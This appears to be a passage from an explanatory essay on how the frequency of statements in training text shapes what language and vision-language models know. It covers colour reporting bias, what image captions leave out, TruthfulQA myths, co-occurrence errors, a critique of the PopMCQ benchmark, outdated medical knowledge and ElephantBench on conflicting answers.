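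The result doesn't show exactly what the models learned from. The phrase counts came from Google Books, not the models' training corpus, and covered only colour words right next to an object's name. A large model may have memorised longer passages that do state the typical colour. Liu and colleagues also suggest that it may have learned how people use "most". Writers describe particular bananas as green but are less likely to write that most bananas are green. The five examples mattered too, since without them GPT-3 scored 71% and PaLM only 53%.

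Set phrases can still mislead a capable model. In *Estimating Commonsense Plausibility through Semantic Shifts*, Cui, Huang and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to rank the colours of sheep, and both ranked black too high. People write "black sheep" mostly about disreputable relatives, so the phrase is common even though the animals are not. This is only one example, and GPT-4 was right about 95% of the time when it had to choose the more typical of two colours for each object in Paik and colleagues' collection.

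Cui and colleagues also found that the way a model is tested changes how much it appears to know. One method ranks colours by the probability the model gives to each sentence. Another compares the model's internal representations of "There is a penguin" and "There is a black penguin", and treats a small difference as a sign that the colour is typical. For the same version of Qwen2, an open model, the first method's rankings had a correlation of 0.50 with people's judgments, while the second method's had a correlation of 0.59. The model therefore had some knowledge of typical colours that its sentence probabilities did not reflect.

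### Unlikely events and impossible ones

A colour is a single property, but describing an event takes a combination of words. Reporting bias should affect events unevenly, because journalists like to report unlikely events but nobody reports impossible ones.

*Event knowledge in large language models* tested this with pairs of sentences made from the same words, so that the frequency of individual words could not decide the result. Some pairs contrasted a possible event with an impossible one, such as "The teacher bought the laptop" and "The laptop bought the teacher". On average, five language models gave the possible version the higher probability in 96% of these pairs, and people rated it higher in all of them. Other pairs contrasted a likely event with an unlikely one, such as a nanny tutoring a boy and a boy tutoring a nanny. On these, the models averaged 78% and people 95%. The largest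 model, with 30 billion parameters, reached 84%.

Reporting bias is one possible reason for the gap. Another is that the impossible sentences break a rule about the verb. A model can learn from many examples that "bought" needs a person as its subject, but a sentence in which a boy tutors his nanny breaks no such rule.

In a second set of pairs, a person always acted on a thing, and the less likely version was unusual but possible, such as an actor winning a battle instead of an award. The models averaged 89% on these pairs, below their score on impossible events, while people scored 99%. So models have difficulty with unlikely events not only when both participants are people. But the researchers did not count how often the events appear in training text, so the role of reporting bias remains a hypothesis.

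People who depend on other people's descriptions can be misled in a similar way. The researchers cite studies in which blind people's beliefs about animal colours matched the inadequate information in what sighted people say.

### What image captions leave out

Training on pictures seems to help somewhat, since a photograph of a banana shows its colour whether or not anybody mentions it. Paik and colleagues trained small programs to read objects' typical colours from models' internal representations. For new objects, the programs' answers correlated at 0.64 with human judgments when they used CLIP, which learns from pictures with captions, and at about 0.55 when they used the best text-only models.

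But models that learn from pictures still depend on what people write about them. Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026), in *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, argue that caption writers regularly leave out four things, and they use Grice's maxims to explain each:

- **Position.** "A cat left of a dog" suggests that the order matters, and leaves unclear whose left it means. "A cat and a dog" avoids both problems.
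- **Number.** Counting six cats takes effort, and readers seldom need more than "a group of cats".
- **Absence.** A picture lacks countless things, so nobody writes that it contains no parrots.
- **Time.** When a boy has thrown a ball, a caption writer has no reason to add that it will come down.

To check this, the researchers searched LAION, a collection of about two billion images with captions from web pages. They looked for words such as "left of", "before" and "not", then read samples to exclude uses like "jeans under $25", where "under" refers to price. They estimated that 0.1% of the captions described position, while 3.2% contained the word "black".

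They then showed models pictures with several possible captions, or asked how many objects a picture contained. Pairs of expert annotators got everything right. The table shows three models' results alongside the share of LAION captions that contain each kind of information. Of the three, only the CLIP model was trained solely on LAION. Molmo is an open model trained on more detailed descriptions, and o1 is a 2024 model from OpenAI.

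| Information needed | Share of LAION captions | Random guessing | Largest CLIP listed | Best Molmo | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position | 0.1% | 25% | 28% | 88% | 98% |
| Number | 1.7% | 11% | 59% | 84% | 88% |
| Absence | 0.1% | 25% | 13% | 41% | 65% |
| Before or after | 0.2% | 50% | 52% | 81% | 97% |

CLIP does worse than guessing on absence because it ignores the word "not". Each question offered four captions of the form "a photo of a shirt that is not red", and three of them were false because they negated something visible in the picture. A model that ignores "not" will choose one of those three. CLIP's result on number may overstate its ability, since the test pictures came from its training data.

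Kamath and colleagues report that open models fell 54 points behind people on average. That figure matches the mean for the ten models trained on data the researchers could examine, six of which are versions of CLIP. The gap varied widely between models, and the best Molmo model was 27 points behind.

To study the effect of scale, the researchers compared 32 CLIP models that differed in size, number of captions and length of training. More computing power did not improve the results on position or time, and helped only very slightly with absence. It did improve the results on number, the most frequently mentioned of the four, but the trend implied that matching people would take several orders of magnitude more. Adding captions translated from other languages didn't help either, which suggests that the omissions are not limited to English speakers.

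### Why scale helped with colour but not with position

In both cases, people fail to write down what they can see, but larger models made up for the omission only for colour. The two studies used different kinds of model and different tests, so no experiment isolates the cause, and several differences probably contribute.

The typical colour of a banana stays the same from text to text, so a model can combine clues from recipes, shopping lists and children's stories. Whether a cat sits to the left of a dog changes from picture to picture, so a model has to learn what "left of" looks like, and it can learn this only from captions that mention position. Adding a million captions that read "a cat and a dog" doesn't help, because none of them indicates which animal is on the left.

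Colour is also easier to transfer to new objects. Kamath and colleagues point out that black looks much the same on shoes and on a horse, whereas a scene before a game looks nothing like a scene before an exam. A model that has learned "yellow" from lemons and taxis can apply it to bananas.

Rarity is only part of the explanation, because 0.1% of two billion captions is still about two million. CLIP's training task also matters. CLIP has to match each picture in a batch with its caption, and the words "cat" and "dog" are usually enough to find the right picture, so learning "left of" would hardly improve its score. A language model, by contrast, has to predict every colour word in its training text.

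The range of sizes also differed. The CLIP models all have fewer than two billion parameters. At 1.3 billion, GPT-3 still did worse on colour than the phrase counts, and its largest gains came at larger sizes. When Kamath and colleagues compared two sizes of LLaVA-1.5, a model that writes answers about pictures, the score on position rose from 38% at seven billion parameters to 62% at 13 billion, but the other three abilities improved little. Their evidence is therefore strong for CLIP and its training method, but weaker for the general claim in the title. They note that such trends could break down at much larger scales.

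### Asking people to state the obvious

If people leave out common knowledge because everyone already knows it, one remedy is to ask them for it. In the Cyc project, engineers entered everyday facts by hand, and the Open Mind Initiative collected them from volunteers online. Later collections include ConceptNet, a network of everyday concepts, and ATOMIC, which contains if-then statements about ordinary events. Researchers trained a model, COMET, on such collections to generate more statements like them. They trained another, VERA, on about seven million statements to judge whether a new one is plausible.

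Collections made by hand can also have a reporting bias. Cyc once concluded that everyone born before 1900 was famous, because all the people from earlier times in its database were. Kamath and colleagues write that large commonsense collections overcame the problem for text, but Cui and colleagues' results suggest a more modest benefit. VERA, which was trained on such collections, ranked the colours of objects with a correlation of 0.59 with people's judgments. Qwen2, a general model without this special training, reached 0.57 when the researchers simply asked it to rank the colours. COMET, which is much smaller than either, reached 0.23.

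For captions, Kamath and colleagues tested how much the request itself matters. They had people describe the same 100 photographs under four sets of instructions. Three came from existing datasets, and the researchers wrote the fourth to ask for all four kinds of missing information. These are the percentages of captions that contained each kind:

| Instructions | Position | Number | Absence | Time |
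|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO (no request for any of the four) | 8 | 23 | 2 | 2 |
| LLaVA-1.5 (asks for number and position) | 17 | 38 | 3 | 0 |
| PixMo (asks for number and position) | 21 | 43 | 12 | 1 |
| New instructions (ask for all four) | 14 | 39 | 52 | 44 |

People had left the information out even though they could easily put it into words. Asking for one kind of information did little to bring out the others. Requiring captions of at least 50 words roughly doubled the mentions of position and number, but still produced none of absence or time. Having a model write the captions doesn't avoid the problem. GPT-4 wrote many of the training texts for LLaVA-1.5 and was asked to include numbers and positions, but many of the resulting statements were wrong.

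There is less evidence that such data improves a model. The researchers could not afford to collect a full training set with their instructions, so they fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5 on 26,000 existing examples, 39% of which involved counting, the same proportion their instructions had produced. Its counting score rose from 49.8% to 54.4%. The same amount of ordinary data, with 7% counting, raised it only to 50.7%. This supports the remedy for counting, but the gain is small compared with the remaining gap of 46 points, and the researchers did not run the same test for the other three.

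### Knowing the obvious and using it

By 2024, the strongest models got nearly all questions about position right. Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 98.5%, and Qwen2-VL, with only seven billion parameters, scored 98.3%. Questions about absence remained difficult. GPT-4o scored 22%, slightly below random guessing, and o1 scored highest at 65%. The developers have not published the details of their training data, so we can't tell whether size, better captions or later training made the difference. Newer models may do better.

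Progress in English may not fully carry over to other languages. *Do LLMs exhibit the same commonsense capabilities across languages?* (2025) compared how well five families of models write sentences that fit common sense in English, Dutch, Spanish and Valencian, and found marked differences between the languages. If models learn obvious facts from scattered traces in text, a language with less text will offer fewer of those traces.

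More recent models have shown a different weakness. In *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) tested 12 language models on everyday problems with an unstated requirement. In the title's example, a person who wants a clean car has to take it to the car wash, however short the distance. The models often missed such requirements and relied on irrelevant details instead, especially numbers. They made this mistake more often when a problem contained more distracting numbers. Some recognised the unstated requirement and still gave an answer that violated it.

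When a model had gone along with a misleading request, Wu and colleagues asked it about the relevant fact separately, and it could often give the right answer. In those cases, the model had learned the obvious fact from its training text, whether the text stated the fact or only reflected it, but had failed to apply it. Adding more such facts to the training data would not necessarily fix this, because the model already had them.

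## What happens when the most common answer is a mistake?

Sometimes most of the training text that answers a question gives the wrong answer. Many false or unsupported beliefs are majority opinions. Martí, Conover and Kidd, in *“Fringe” beliefs aren’t fringe*, analysed a 2020 survey of 1,717 Americans, weighted to resemble the whole population. About 70% thought handwriting analysis can reveal a person's personality. The median participant took the unsupported side on nine of 30 statements, and 98% of participants did so on at least one.

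The survey is also relevant to the idea that models sort writers into truthful and untruthful types. Only 13 of the 30 beliefs were associated with a significantly higher number of other unsupported beliefs. If nearly everyone is wrong about something, and being wrong about handwriting is a poor predictor of a person's other opinions, there will be few reliably truthful writers for a model to learn from.

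### A test made of popular mistakes

Lin and colleagues built TruthfulQA in 2021 to measure how often models repeat such mistakes. It has 817 short questions in 38 categories, including health, law, conspiracies and fiction. They first wrote questions that some people would answer wrongly, tried them on the largest GPT-3 model, and threw out the ones it consistently got right, which left 437. With that experience, they wrote another 380 that they expected to mislead people and models, and kept these without testing them.

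An answer counted as true only if it was literally true of the real world, so "Libras have friendly personalities" would fail. "No comment" counted as true because it asserts nothing false, so the researchers also recorded whether each answer was informative.

The best model was GPT-3 with a prompt that encouraged truthful answers. It avoided falsehood on 58% of the questions, but many of those answers were evasive, since only 21% of its answers were both true and informative. One person, who answered 250 of the questions with access to the internet, scored 94% and 87% on the same measures.

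Larger models gave fewer truthful answers. In the GPT-Neo/J family, the largest model was 17% less truthful than one a sixtieth of its size. Asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 model replied, "You smash a mirror," while the largest replied that you will have seven years of bad luck.

As that example suggests, the scoring rule helped small models because it counts an empty answer as true. But the researchers also ran a multiple-choice version, in which a model can't get credit for saying nothing. Larger models did worse there too, and no model did significantly better than guessing.

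### Imitation or confusion?

A model might fail these questions because people often write the false answer, or because the questions are oddly phrased. Lin and colleagues made three checks. They changed one to three words in each question to turn it into ordinary trivia of the same form, and larger models did better than smaller ones on these. They also paraphrased the original questions, which hardly changed the scores. Finally, they tested the GPT-Neo/J models, which they had not used to choose the questions, and these also did worse as they got larger, as GPT-3 had.

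Together these results make odd phrasing an unlikely explanation, but as the researchers acknowledge, they don't rule out every other weakness. None of the checks measured how often the false answers appear in the training text, so the link to frequency is an inference, though a reasonable one for the false answers about cracked knuckles and broken mirrors.

Some of the errors also show that a sentence can be common without many people believing it. GPT-3 answered that all artificial intelligences follow the Three Laws of Robotics, which come from Isaac Asimov's fiction. Many texts repeat the laws, but few of their writers think real machines obey them. The model had learned the statement but failed to keep it in the context of fiction.

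### What a TruthfulQA score means now

The researchers' choice of questions lowers GPT-3's score, because GPT-3 had already answered more than half of them wrongly. The 58% is therefore a poor estimate of how often GPT-3 would mislead an ordinary user, and comparing GPT-3 with a later model favours the later one.

A high score is hard to interpret for other reasons. A model can get many of the questions right by habitually answering "no", which may explain part of Alpaca's improvement after fine-tuning. In 2025 Alex Turner and Mark Kurzeja showed that a few simple rules could pick the right option in about 80% of the original multiple-choice questions without using the question. The questions and answers have also been public since 2021, so newer models may have been trained on them. Such a model could give the right answer about mirrors and still repeat dozens of myths that the test leaves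 out.

OpenAI reported in 2023 that its GPT-4 base model did only slightly better on TruthfulQA than GPT-3.5, but improved greatly after training on human feedback. Together with Alpaca's improvement, this suggests that post-training accounts for much more of the gain in later models than size does.

It is less clear why larger models stopped doing worse. In *Inverse Scaling*, McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues (2023) describe a public contest to find tasks on which larger models do worse. They awarded prizes to 11 of the 99 entries. They attributed the decline on only one of the winning tasks, in formal logic, mainly to models copying bad patterns from their training text. In four others, something familiar overrode an instruction. For example, when asked to repeat a sentence containing the misspelling "prios", larger models more often corrected it to "priors".

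On several of the winning tasks, performance fell as models grew, then rose again in Google's larger PaLM models. McKenzie and colleagues conclude that a trend among small models may reverse in larger ones. For popular myths, one plausible reason is that a small model learns the myth, while a larger one also learns the articles that debunk it and the kinds of questions those articles answer. Neither the contest nor TruthfulQA tested that explanation.

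### The pull of a familiar name

A model can also give a wrong answer that hardly anyone has asserted, because the name in that answer often appears near the subject. In an invented example from Kang and Choi (2023), *Impact of Co-occurrence on Factual Knowledge of Large Language Models*, 246 documents name both Canada and Toronto, and only 19 name both Canada and Ottawa. A model that relies on these counts answers "Toronto" when asked for the capital of Canada. The 246 documents could all be accurate reports about business or ice hockey in Toronto.

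For the experiment itself, they used four models trained on the Pile, a published corpus, so they could count the documents. The models completed short factual sentences. These are some of the errors made by the largest, the six-billion-parameter GPT-J, with the number of documents that name both the subject and the answer:

| Sentence to complete | Right answer | GPT-J's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Bell Labs is owned by | Nokia (1,744) | Google (5,167) |
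| Yutaka Abe died in | Kyoto (14) | Tokyo (43) |
| *La Promesse* was created in | Belgium (87) | France (3,420) |

In 38% of GPT-J's errors, its answer appeared with the subject in more documents than the right answer did. The share was 95% for the facts whose subject and right answer appeared together least often. That rise is partly automatic, because when the right answer almost never appears with the subject, nearly any plausible wrong answer will have a higher count. A higher count can't explain the other 62% of errors, since the wrong answer didn't have one.

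Favoring the most common answer is usually a good habit. When Kang and Choi limited the choices to suitable answers, such as cities for a place of death, picking the one that appeared with the subject in the most documents was right about 60% of the time, and GPT-J did no better. Fine-tuning the model on only the less mentioned half of a set of facts helped it learn the rare facts in that set, but not other rare facts.

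Word frequency can mislead a model in the same way when it has to reason from a sentence. In *Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks*, McKenna, Li and colleagues (2023) asked three large models whether one statement follows from another. Specific words tend to be rarer than general ones, so an inference from a rarer word to a more common one is often valid, and a model can use frequency as a shortcut. For example, "sprint" is rarer than "run", and anyone who sprints also runs.

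To test whether models use this shortcut, the researchers replaced the first statement in each pair with a randomly chosen one, so that the second should no longer follow. They also replaced names with labels such as "location X", so that models couldn't recall facts about a real place. GPT-3.5 still classified the second statement as following from the first in 24% of cases when the second's main phrase was at least five times more common in books than the first's, and in 14% when it was at least five times rarer. The rates were 27% and 18% for LLaMA, and 12% and 6% for PaLM.

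With the real names left in, the gap was smaller in relative terms, and the models relied more on whether the conclusion was familiar. GPT-3.5 accepted 41% of the conclusions that it judged true on their own and 19% of the rest, although the random first statement supported neither. A "yes" is correct only if the conclusion follows from the first statement, even when the conclusion is true. McKenna and colleagues counted every "yes" as an error without checking each random pair, so a few may have been correct.

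To avoid this kind of error, a model has to learn which of the many statements linking Canada to a city are about its capital. Correcting people's beliefs wouldn't help, because this error, unlike a popular myth, doesn't come from a false belief.

### A benchmark of famous wrong answers

Abdallah, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options*, tried to isolate the effect of an answer's popularity with PopMCQ, a set of 12,210 multiple-choice questions. OpenAI's GPT-4o proposed 20 wrong answers for each question, and the researchers used Wikipedia page views to choose three of them for each version of the question. For the "popular trap", they chose the three most popular, all more popular than the right answer. For the "reverse control", they aimed to choose three that were less popular than the right answer.

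Their main result comes from the popular trap, in which the right answer is always the least popular of the four options. For DeepSeek-V2-Lite, an open model, they report a correlation of −0.89 between whether an answer was right and the chosen option's popularity. They take this as evidence that models prefer famous wrong answers to obscure right ones. But in this design every error must land on a more popular option than the right answer, whatever caused the error.

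We can estimate how much of the correlation the design produces. Suppose a model gets a share p of the questions right, and every right answer has a lower popularity score than every wrong choice. If the scores contain no ties, the rank correlation is

−√(3p(1 − p)).

A program that guessed at random would be right a quarter of the time and would have a correlation of −0.75. DeepSeek was right 31% of the time, which gives −0.80. Ties push the correlation further towards −1, and they are common because the most popular option in each question always scores exactly 1. On the largest of the four sets of questions, Microsoft's Phi-4 was right 73% of the time. The formula gives a correlation of −0.77, and the reported correlation is −0.75.

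The formula also undermines Abdallah and colleagues' conclusion that larger models are just as biased as smaller ones. They based it on the Qwen2.5 family, where the correlation only moved from −0.895 to −0.845 while accuracy rose from 37% to 58%. The formula gives −0.84 and −0.86 for those accuracies, so the correlation would have stayed about the same even if the larger model's errors had nothing to do with fame.

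The researchers also tried to rule out ignorance as an explanation. They first asked five models the questions without any options, then repeated the ones each model had answered correctly, this time with wrong options more popular than the right answer. In 99.8% of their errors, the models chose an option more popular than the right one, but this is expected because the wrong options were selected for their popularity. The 48% error rate is more interesting, since the models had just answered all of these questions correctly without options. To attribute those errors to popularity, we would need the models' results on the same questions with obscure wrong options.

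### Swapping famous options for obscure ones

A better test compares accuracy in the popular trap with accuracy in the reverse control, where the question and the right answer stay the same. These are the percentages of right answers, on one set of 874 questions except in the last row:

| Model | Popular wrong options | Less popular wrong options |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 58.7 | 67.3 |
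| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55.4 | 64.6 |
| Llama-3-8B | 45.5 | 44.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 42.0 | 41.8 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 33.6 | 31.0 |
| Average of 22 open models, all four sets | 43.8 | 43.3 |

The open models hardly changed. Abdallah and colleagues suggest one reason may be that a world-famous name is easier to rule out than an obscure but fitting one. If so, the swap has two effects that may cancel out.

The researchers also point out that 29% of the errors in the popular trap were on questions that the same model got right in the reverse control. They take this to mean that a lack of knowledge can't explain those errors. But models also went from right in the trap to wrong in the control. On the largest set, the 22 models went from wrong to right on 14% of all questions, and their average scores of 51% in the trap and 45% in the control imply that they went from right to wrong on about 21%. Much of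 this switching probably reflects guesses among different sets of options.

The reverse control also doesn't fully match its description. When GPT-4o had not proposed enough obscure wrong answers, the researchers reused the ordinary version of the question, with wrong answers picked at random. Many questions must be of this kind, because the models' choices on the set in the table were slightly more popular on average than the right answers. That could not happen if the right answer were always the most popular option. Any effect of fame could therefore be larger than these comparisons show.

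Claude and Gemini lost about nine points when the wrong options were popular. Until someone resolves a conflict in the results, this is weak evidence that popularity influenced their answers. On those questions, the right answer is the least popular option, so any choice from the more popular half is an error. Claude reportedly chose from that half 50.5% of the time but was wrong only 41.3% of the time. Gemini's figures are 52.1% and 44.6%. At least one figure in each pair must be wrong, unless the researchers calculated them on different questions.

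Another version of PopMCQ allows a more direct comparison, though Abdallah and colleagues use it to study something else. The right option is "None of the above", and the wrong options are one famous name and two obscure ones. Models chose the famous name 34% of the time and "None of the above" 11% of the time, which leaves about 27% for each obscure name. Since all three names are wrong, knowing the answer can't explain why models chose the famous one more often. Models seem to favour the famous name modestly here, but they avoid "None of the above" much more strongly.

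### Correcting for fame

Abdallah and colleagues also propose a correction, PopDebias, which lowers the probability of popular options after the model has produced its answer. It first estimates a bias strength, b, from the model's confidence and the popularity of the options. A small set of questions with known answers, by default 10% of the total, teaches the program how to make this estimate. It then multiplies the probability of each option by

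1 − b × (popularity of the option / popularity of the most popular option)

and rescales the results to add up to one. A last step moves all the probabilities closer together to reduce overconfidence, but it leaves their order unchanged.

In the researchers' example, a model gives four options probabilities of 40%, 25%, 20% and 15%. Their popularity scores are 0.92, 0.60, 0.35 and 0.40, and the third option is correct. With b set to 0.732, the first option keeps 27% of its original weight and the third keeps 72%. After rescaling, the third option has the highest probability at 30%, followed by the second at 27% and the first at 22%.

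In the popular trap, the correction raised the average accuracy of the 22 models from 43.8% to 75.8%. But always choosing the least popular option would score 100% there, even without reading the questions. Falcon-7B rose from 26.5%, close to random guessing, to 76.2%. Little of that gain can have come from Falcon's own knowledge, because the correction supplied information about how the researchers built the test.

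With randomly chosen wrong options, the average gain was about seven points. Even that gain may not carry over to other tests, because the right answers in PopMCQ tend to be obscure. In the largest set, 53% of them score below 0.1 on a popularity scale that runs up to 1.

PopDebias should do harm when the most popular option is right, because it can turn right answers into wrong ones but can't correct wrong ones. It shrinks the right answer's probability by at least as much as any other option's, so if the model preferred another option, the right answer can't overtake it. Abdallah and colleagues report that the correction does no harm when the popular answer is right, because average accuracy in the reverse control rose from 43.3% to 45.8%.

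The reported gain must therefore come from the reused ordinary questions, in which some wrong options are more popular than the right answer. It may hide losses on the questions that the reverse control was meant to contain. The published averages combine the two kinds of question, so they don't show how large any such losses are.

### The favourite answer is seldom the commonest word

If models simply favoured frequent answers, they should also do so when no answer is wrong. In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) gave 105 models 96 prompts such as "Name a tree. Reply with one word only", usually eight times each. The models agreed closely. "Oak" made up 95% of the trees and "carrot" 92% of the vegetables. When the prompt was just "Pick a word", 46% of the answers were "serendipity".

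Parikh compared these answers with a list of how often English words occur in several large collections of text. In just 14 of the 96 categories, the models' most common answer was also the most frequent English word among the answers they gave. "Potato" is a more common word than "carrot" but made up just 4 of 828 vegetables. "Serendipity" ranked 113th in frequency among the 122 different words that models picked. If models had drawn from their answers in proportion to word frequency, the answers they actually gave most often would have averaged 12% of responses instead of 63%.

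Frequency still had some influence. Within a category, models tended to give more common words as answers more often, with an average rank correlation of 0.30. Parikh concludes that frequency helps determine which words are available to a model, but something else determines which of them it gives as an answer.

The census rules out the simple explanation that a model names the vegetable mentioned most often in its training data, but the model may still name the one most often given as an answer. Recipes mention potatoes constantly without offering them as an example of a vegetable. Next-token training would favour the word that most often follows a request to name a vegetable, which Parikh did not count. And because "potato" is also a correct answer, the census tests which correct answer a model chooses, not whether it answers correctly.

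Such strong agreement is still hard to explain by answer shares alone. In 18 of the 20 categories for which Parikh had comparable data from people, the models' answers were more concentrated than people's. Parikh requested a temperature of 1, so the sampling should not have exaggerated the share of the models' most likely answers. In open models with saved copies from each stage of post-training, the largest single shift towards the common answers came during supervised fine-tuning. Human-written text may make "carrot" a likely answer, but later training seems to be much of the reason it is almost the only one.

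## What happens when the correct answer is new or held by a minority?

When a mistake is popular, better-informed writers have usually given the right answer. A correct answer can also be outnumbered because it is too new for many people to have written it down, or because most experts reject it. Recent changes are easier to study because researchers know when the answer changed and which answer is now correct.

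### Why old answers stay ahead

Suppose everyone who writes about a question switches to a new answer on the same day. If the old answer had been standard for 40 years and people write the same amount every year, the new one needs 40 years to appear as often in the total. If yearly output instead grows by 5%, the total ever written doubles about every 14 years, so the new answer catches up in about 14 years. Web text is mostly recent, which speeds this up further, but real writers switch gradually and old pages stay online, which slows it down.

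In *Facts Fade Fast*, Vladika, Dhaini and Matthes (2025) looked for this effect in medicine. They used reviews by Cochrane, an international organisation that gathers the research on a medical question and draws a conclusion from it. A language model turned the abstracts of 16,501 reviews into questions, each with one of three verdicts: supported, refuted or not enough information. Cochrane had reviewed 1,535 of the questions more than once, and the verdict had changed for 512 of them. In 2011, for example, a review found too little evidence to say whether long-term antibiotics prevent repeated urinary infections in children. By 2019 the evidence supported a small benefit.

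Vladika and colleagues put these 512 questions to eight models released between 2023 and early 2025. The models gave the outdated verdict between 32% and 41% of the time, which the researchers interpret as consistent reliance on outdated knowledge. But guessing at random among the three verdicts would give the outdated one 33% of the time, and always answering "not enough information" would give it 46% of the time, because that was the most common early verdict. Six models' answers matched the old verdicts better than the new ones, and two models' answers matched the new ones better, but the average difference across the eight was only about half a point out of 100.

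The researchers searched for each review's title in Dolma, the published corpus used to train OLMo 2, and found that the average count fell almost steadily from the oldest reviews to the newest. Yet OLMo 2 gave the outdated verdict least often of the eight models. Title counts are also a rough measure of how much text supports each verdict, because an updated Cochrane review usually keeps its old title, and a page that cites it may report either verdict.

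The results on the full set of questions are more informative. Across five models, the average score was lower for every year after 2016 than for any year before. The models' training data ran into 2023, so a lack of newer text can't explain most of the drop. Questions from newer reviews may be harder, but the models had probably learned older medicine better. There is much weaker evidence that they kept giving old answers after Cochrane had revised them.

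### New facts that don't displace old ones

In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) tested what happens to an old answer when a model learns a new one. They invented 150 facts, such as the name of a drug that cures a fictional disease, and trained eight open models on ten differently worded sentences about each fact. Once a model knew the facts, the researchers replaced the answer in every sentence and continued training.

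When asked to name the cure, the models gave the new drug and almost never the old one. But when asked about each drug separately, they answered yes, it was the cure, for both. When a question asks for a name, the two drugs share a limited amount of probability, so raising one lowers the other. A yes-or-no question about the old drug doesn't compare it with the new one, and none of the new sentences stated that the old answer was wrong. Davidson and colleagues point out that this omission is common in real text, because people who report a new fact seldom mention the one it replaces.

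They looked for the same pattern in GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 with questions about the Billboard Hot 100, a weekly American song chart. The models had more trouble rejecting a song that had held the same position a week earlier or later than a random song from the top ten. This is only a loose parallel, since each song did hold the position in its own week, and a model that mixes up dates would make the same mistake. For Gemini 3 Flash, songs from later weeks were about as misleading as songs from earlier weeks, which suggests confusion about dates more than a bias toward older facts. GPT-5.4 was misled more easily by songs from earlier weeks.

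In the experiment with invented facts, the new answer also had the advantage of coming last in training. *Specialists Learn Faster* (Zhao and Zhu, 2026) tested how much training order matters when frequencies stay the same. Zhao and Zhu wrote records of fictional people whose employers and other details changed between 2000 and 2024. They trained some models on each person's records in date order and others on the same records shuffled.

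Models trained in date order did well on the last period they were trained on and poorly on the others. Models trained on shuffled records did reasonably well on every period when the question named a year. These models had to learn to use the date to tell a person's successive employers apart. Models trained in date order were also easier to correct later, needing 27% to 58% fewer training steps to learn a new fact. So a model can favor a recent answer even when that answer isn't more frequent, but a developer who relies on order alone risks the model losing facts about the past.

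If a fact changes after training ends, the new answer appears nowhere in the corpus, and the old one may have an answer share of 100%. In *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models*, Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues (2026) asked six models who held various posts, such as head of government or team coach, and who owned various companies. Measures of the models' confidence did no better than chance at detecting which facts had changed since training. But a simple formula applied to the models' internal numbers scored 0.80 to 0.93, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

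The models can't have known about changes that happened after their training data ended, so the signal presumably reflects clues about which facts were likely to change soon, such as how long a coach had already been in the job. It could still be useful. In a simulation where a system could look up only 20% of its answers, choosing them by this signal caught 63% of the outdated facts, compared with 49% when choosing them by how changeable such facts usually are.

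### When the revised advice is in the prompt

A model that is given new information still has to apply it. In *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge*, Zeng, Zhan and colleagues (2026) collected 1,709 changes to medical guidelines. They showed 14 models the old recommendation along with evidence from the new guideline and asked for an updated recommendation. Another model graded the answers.

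The best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, recognised 98.0% of the changes, and 91.6% of its recommendations were clinically correct. But it applied the change in full only 77.9% of the time. For Qwen3-4B, a much smaller model, the figures were 90.8%, 80.2% and 58.5%.

Old advice repeated often in the training data accounts for few of the remaining errors. More than 40% of Qwen's answers failed to apply the change in full, but only 5.9% kept outdated content. More often, the model left out a condition, misstated how strongly the guideline recommended something, or applied the advice to the wrong group of patients. Some of the outdated content may also have come from the prompt, which included the old recommendation.

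Telling Qwen to prioritize the revised evidence lowered the share of answers with outdated content to 4.3%, but did not significantly increase the share that applied the change in full. The omissions can matter to patients, since two clinicians who assessed a sample of the answers judged 61 of the 144 incomplete ones clinically incorrect.

### Remembering both answers

In the medical examples, a later review or guideline replaced an earlier one. Often, though, two answers circulate and neither has officially replaced the other. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (Pan, Lu and colleagues, 2026) introduces ElephantBench, which tests whether models recall both.

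The questions came from web documents that a standard quality filter would remove from a training corpus, which were chosen because they contain many rarely mentioned facts. A language model compared documents on the same subject and marked those that disagreed. Another model wrote 8,254 questions from 4,127 disagreements. A program then searched the web for independent, authoritative support for each answer, and people checked the results, which left 1,094 questions. One question is what birth date sources report for Mother Teresa, and its reference answers are 26 and 27 August 1910.

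The researchers tested 32 models without giving them access to documents or search. An answer counted as complete if it gave every reference answer and nothing incorrect, and as partial if it gave only some of them and nothing incorrect. All other answers failed. These are some of the results, in percentages:

| Model | Complete | Partial | Failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 52.4 | 45.3 | 2.4 |
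| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 50.4 | 47.4 | 2.2 |
| GPT-5.5 | 50.2 | 47.2 | 2.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 44.2 | 50.5 | 5.4 |
| Qwen3.5, 397 billion parameters | 32.3 | 59.2 | 8.5 |
| Qwen3.5, 2 billion parameters | 1.7 | 17.0 | 81.4 |

The strongest models almost always gave at least one of the two answers but gave both only about half the time. The largest Qwen3.5 model failed far less often than the smallest, but many of its additional successes were only partial. Reasoning before answering raised GPT-5.6 Sol's share of complete answers by 14 points but slightly lowered the share for two smaller models. In some cases, a model gave both answers without reasoning, but with reasoning it treated one as the consensus and left out the other.

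Different models also missed different answers. At least one of the 32 models gave both answers for 81% of the questions, but none did for the other 206.

Pan and colleagues then counted how many documents in their corpus supported each answer and estimated the effect of each count while holding the other fixed. When the number of documents supporting the dominant answer rose by one standard deviation (a typical amount of variation), partial answers rose by 14.2 percentage points and failures fell by 10.2. Since the three outcomes add up to 100%, complete answers must have fallen by about 4 points. The same increase for the less common answer raised complete answers by 15.1 points and lowered partial ones by 15.4, while failures hardly changed. More text supporting the dominant answer was therefore associated with knowing something about the subject, and more text supporting the less common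 answer with mentioning that sources disagree.

These are correlations, and the counts come from one corpus, not from each model's training data. The score can also show that a model leaves out a less common answer, but not whether that answer is true. Mother Teresa was born on 26 August and baptised the next day. A model that gives only the 26th is right, but ElephantBench counts its answer as partial. A model that learned both dates but rejects the 27th as her birthday gets the same score as one that never learned the second date.

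### What a count would have shown about ulcers

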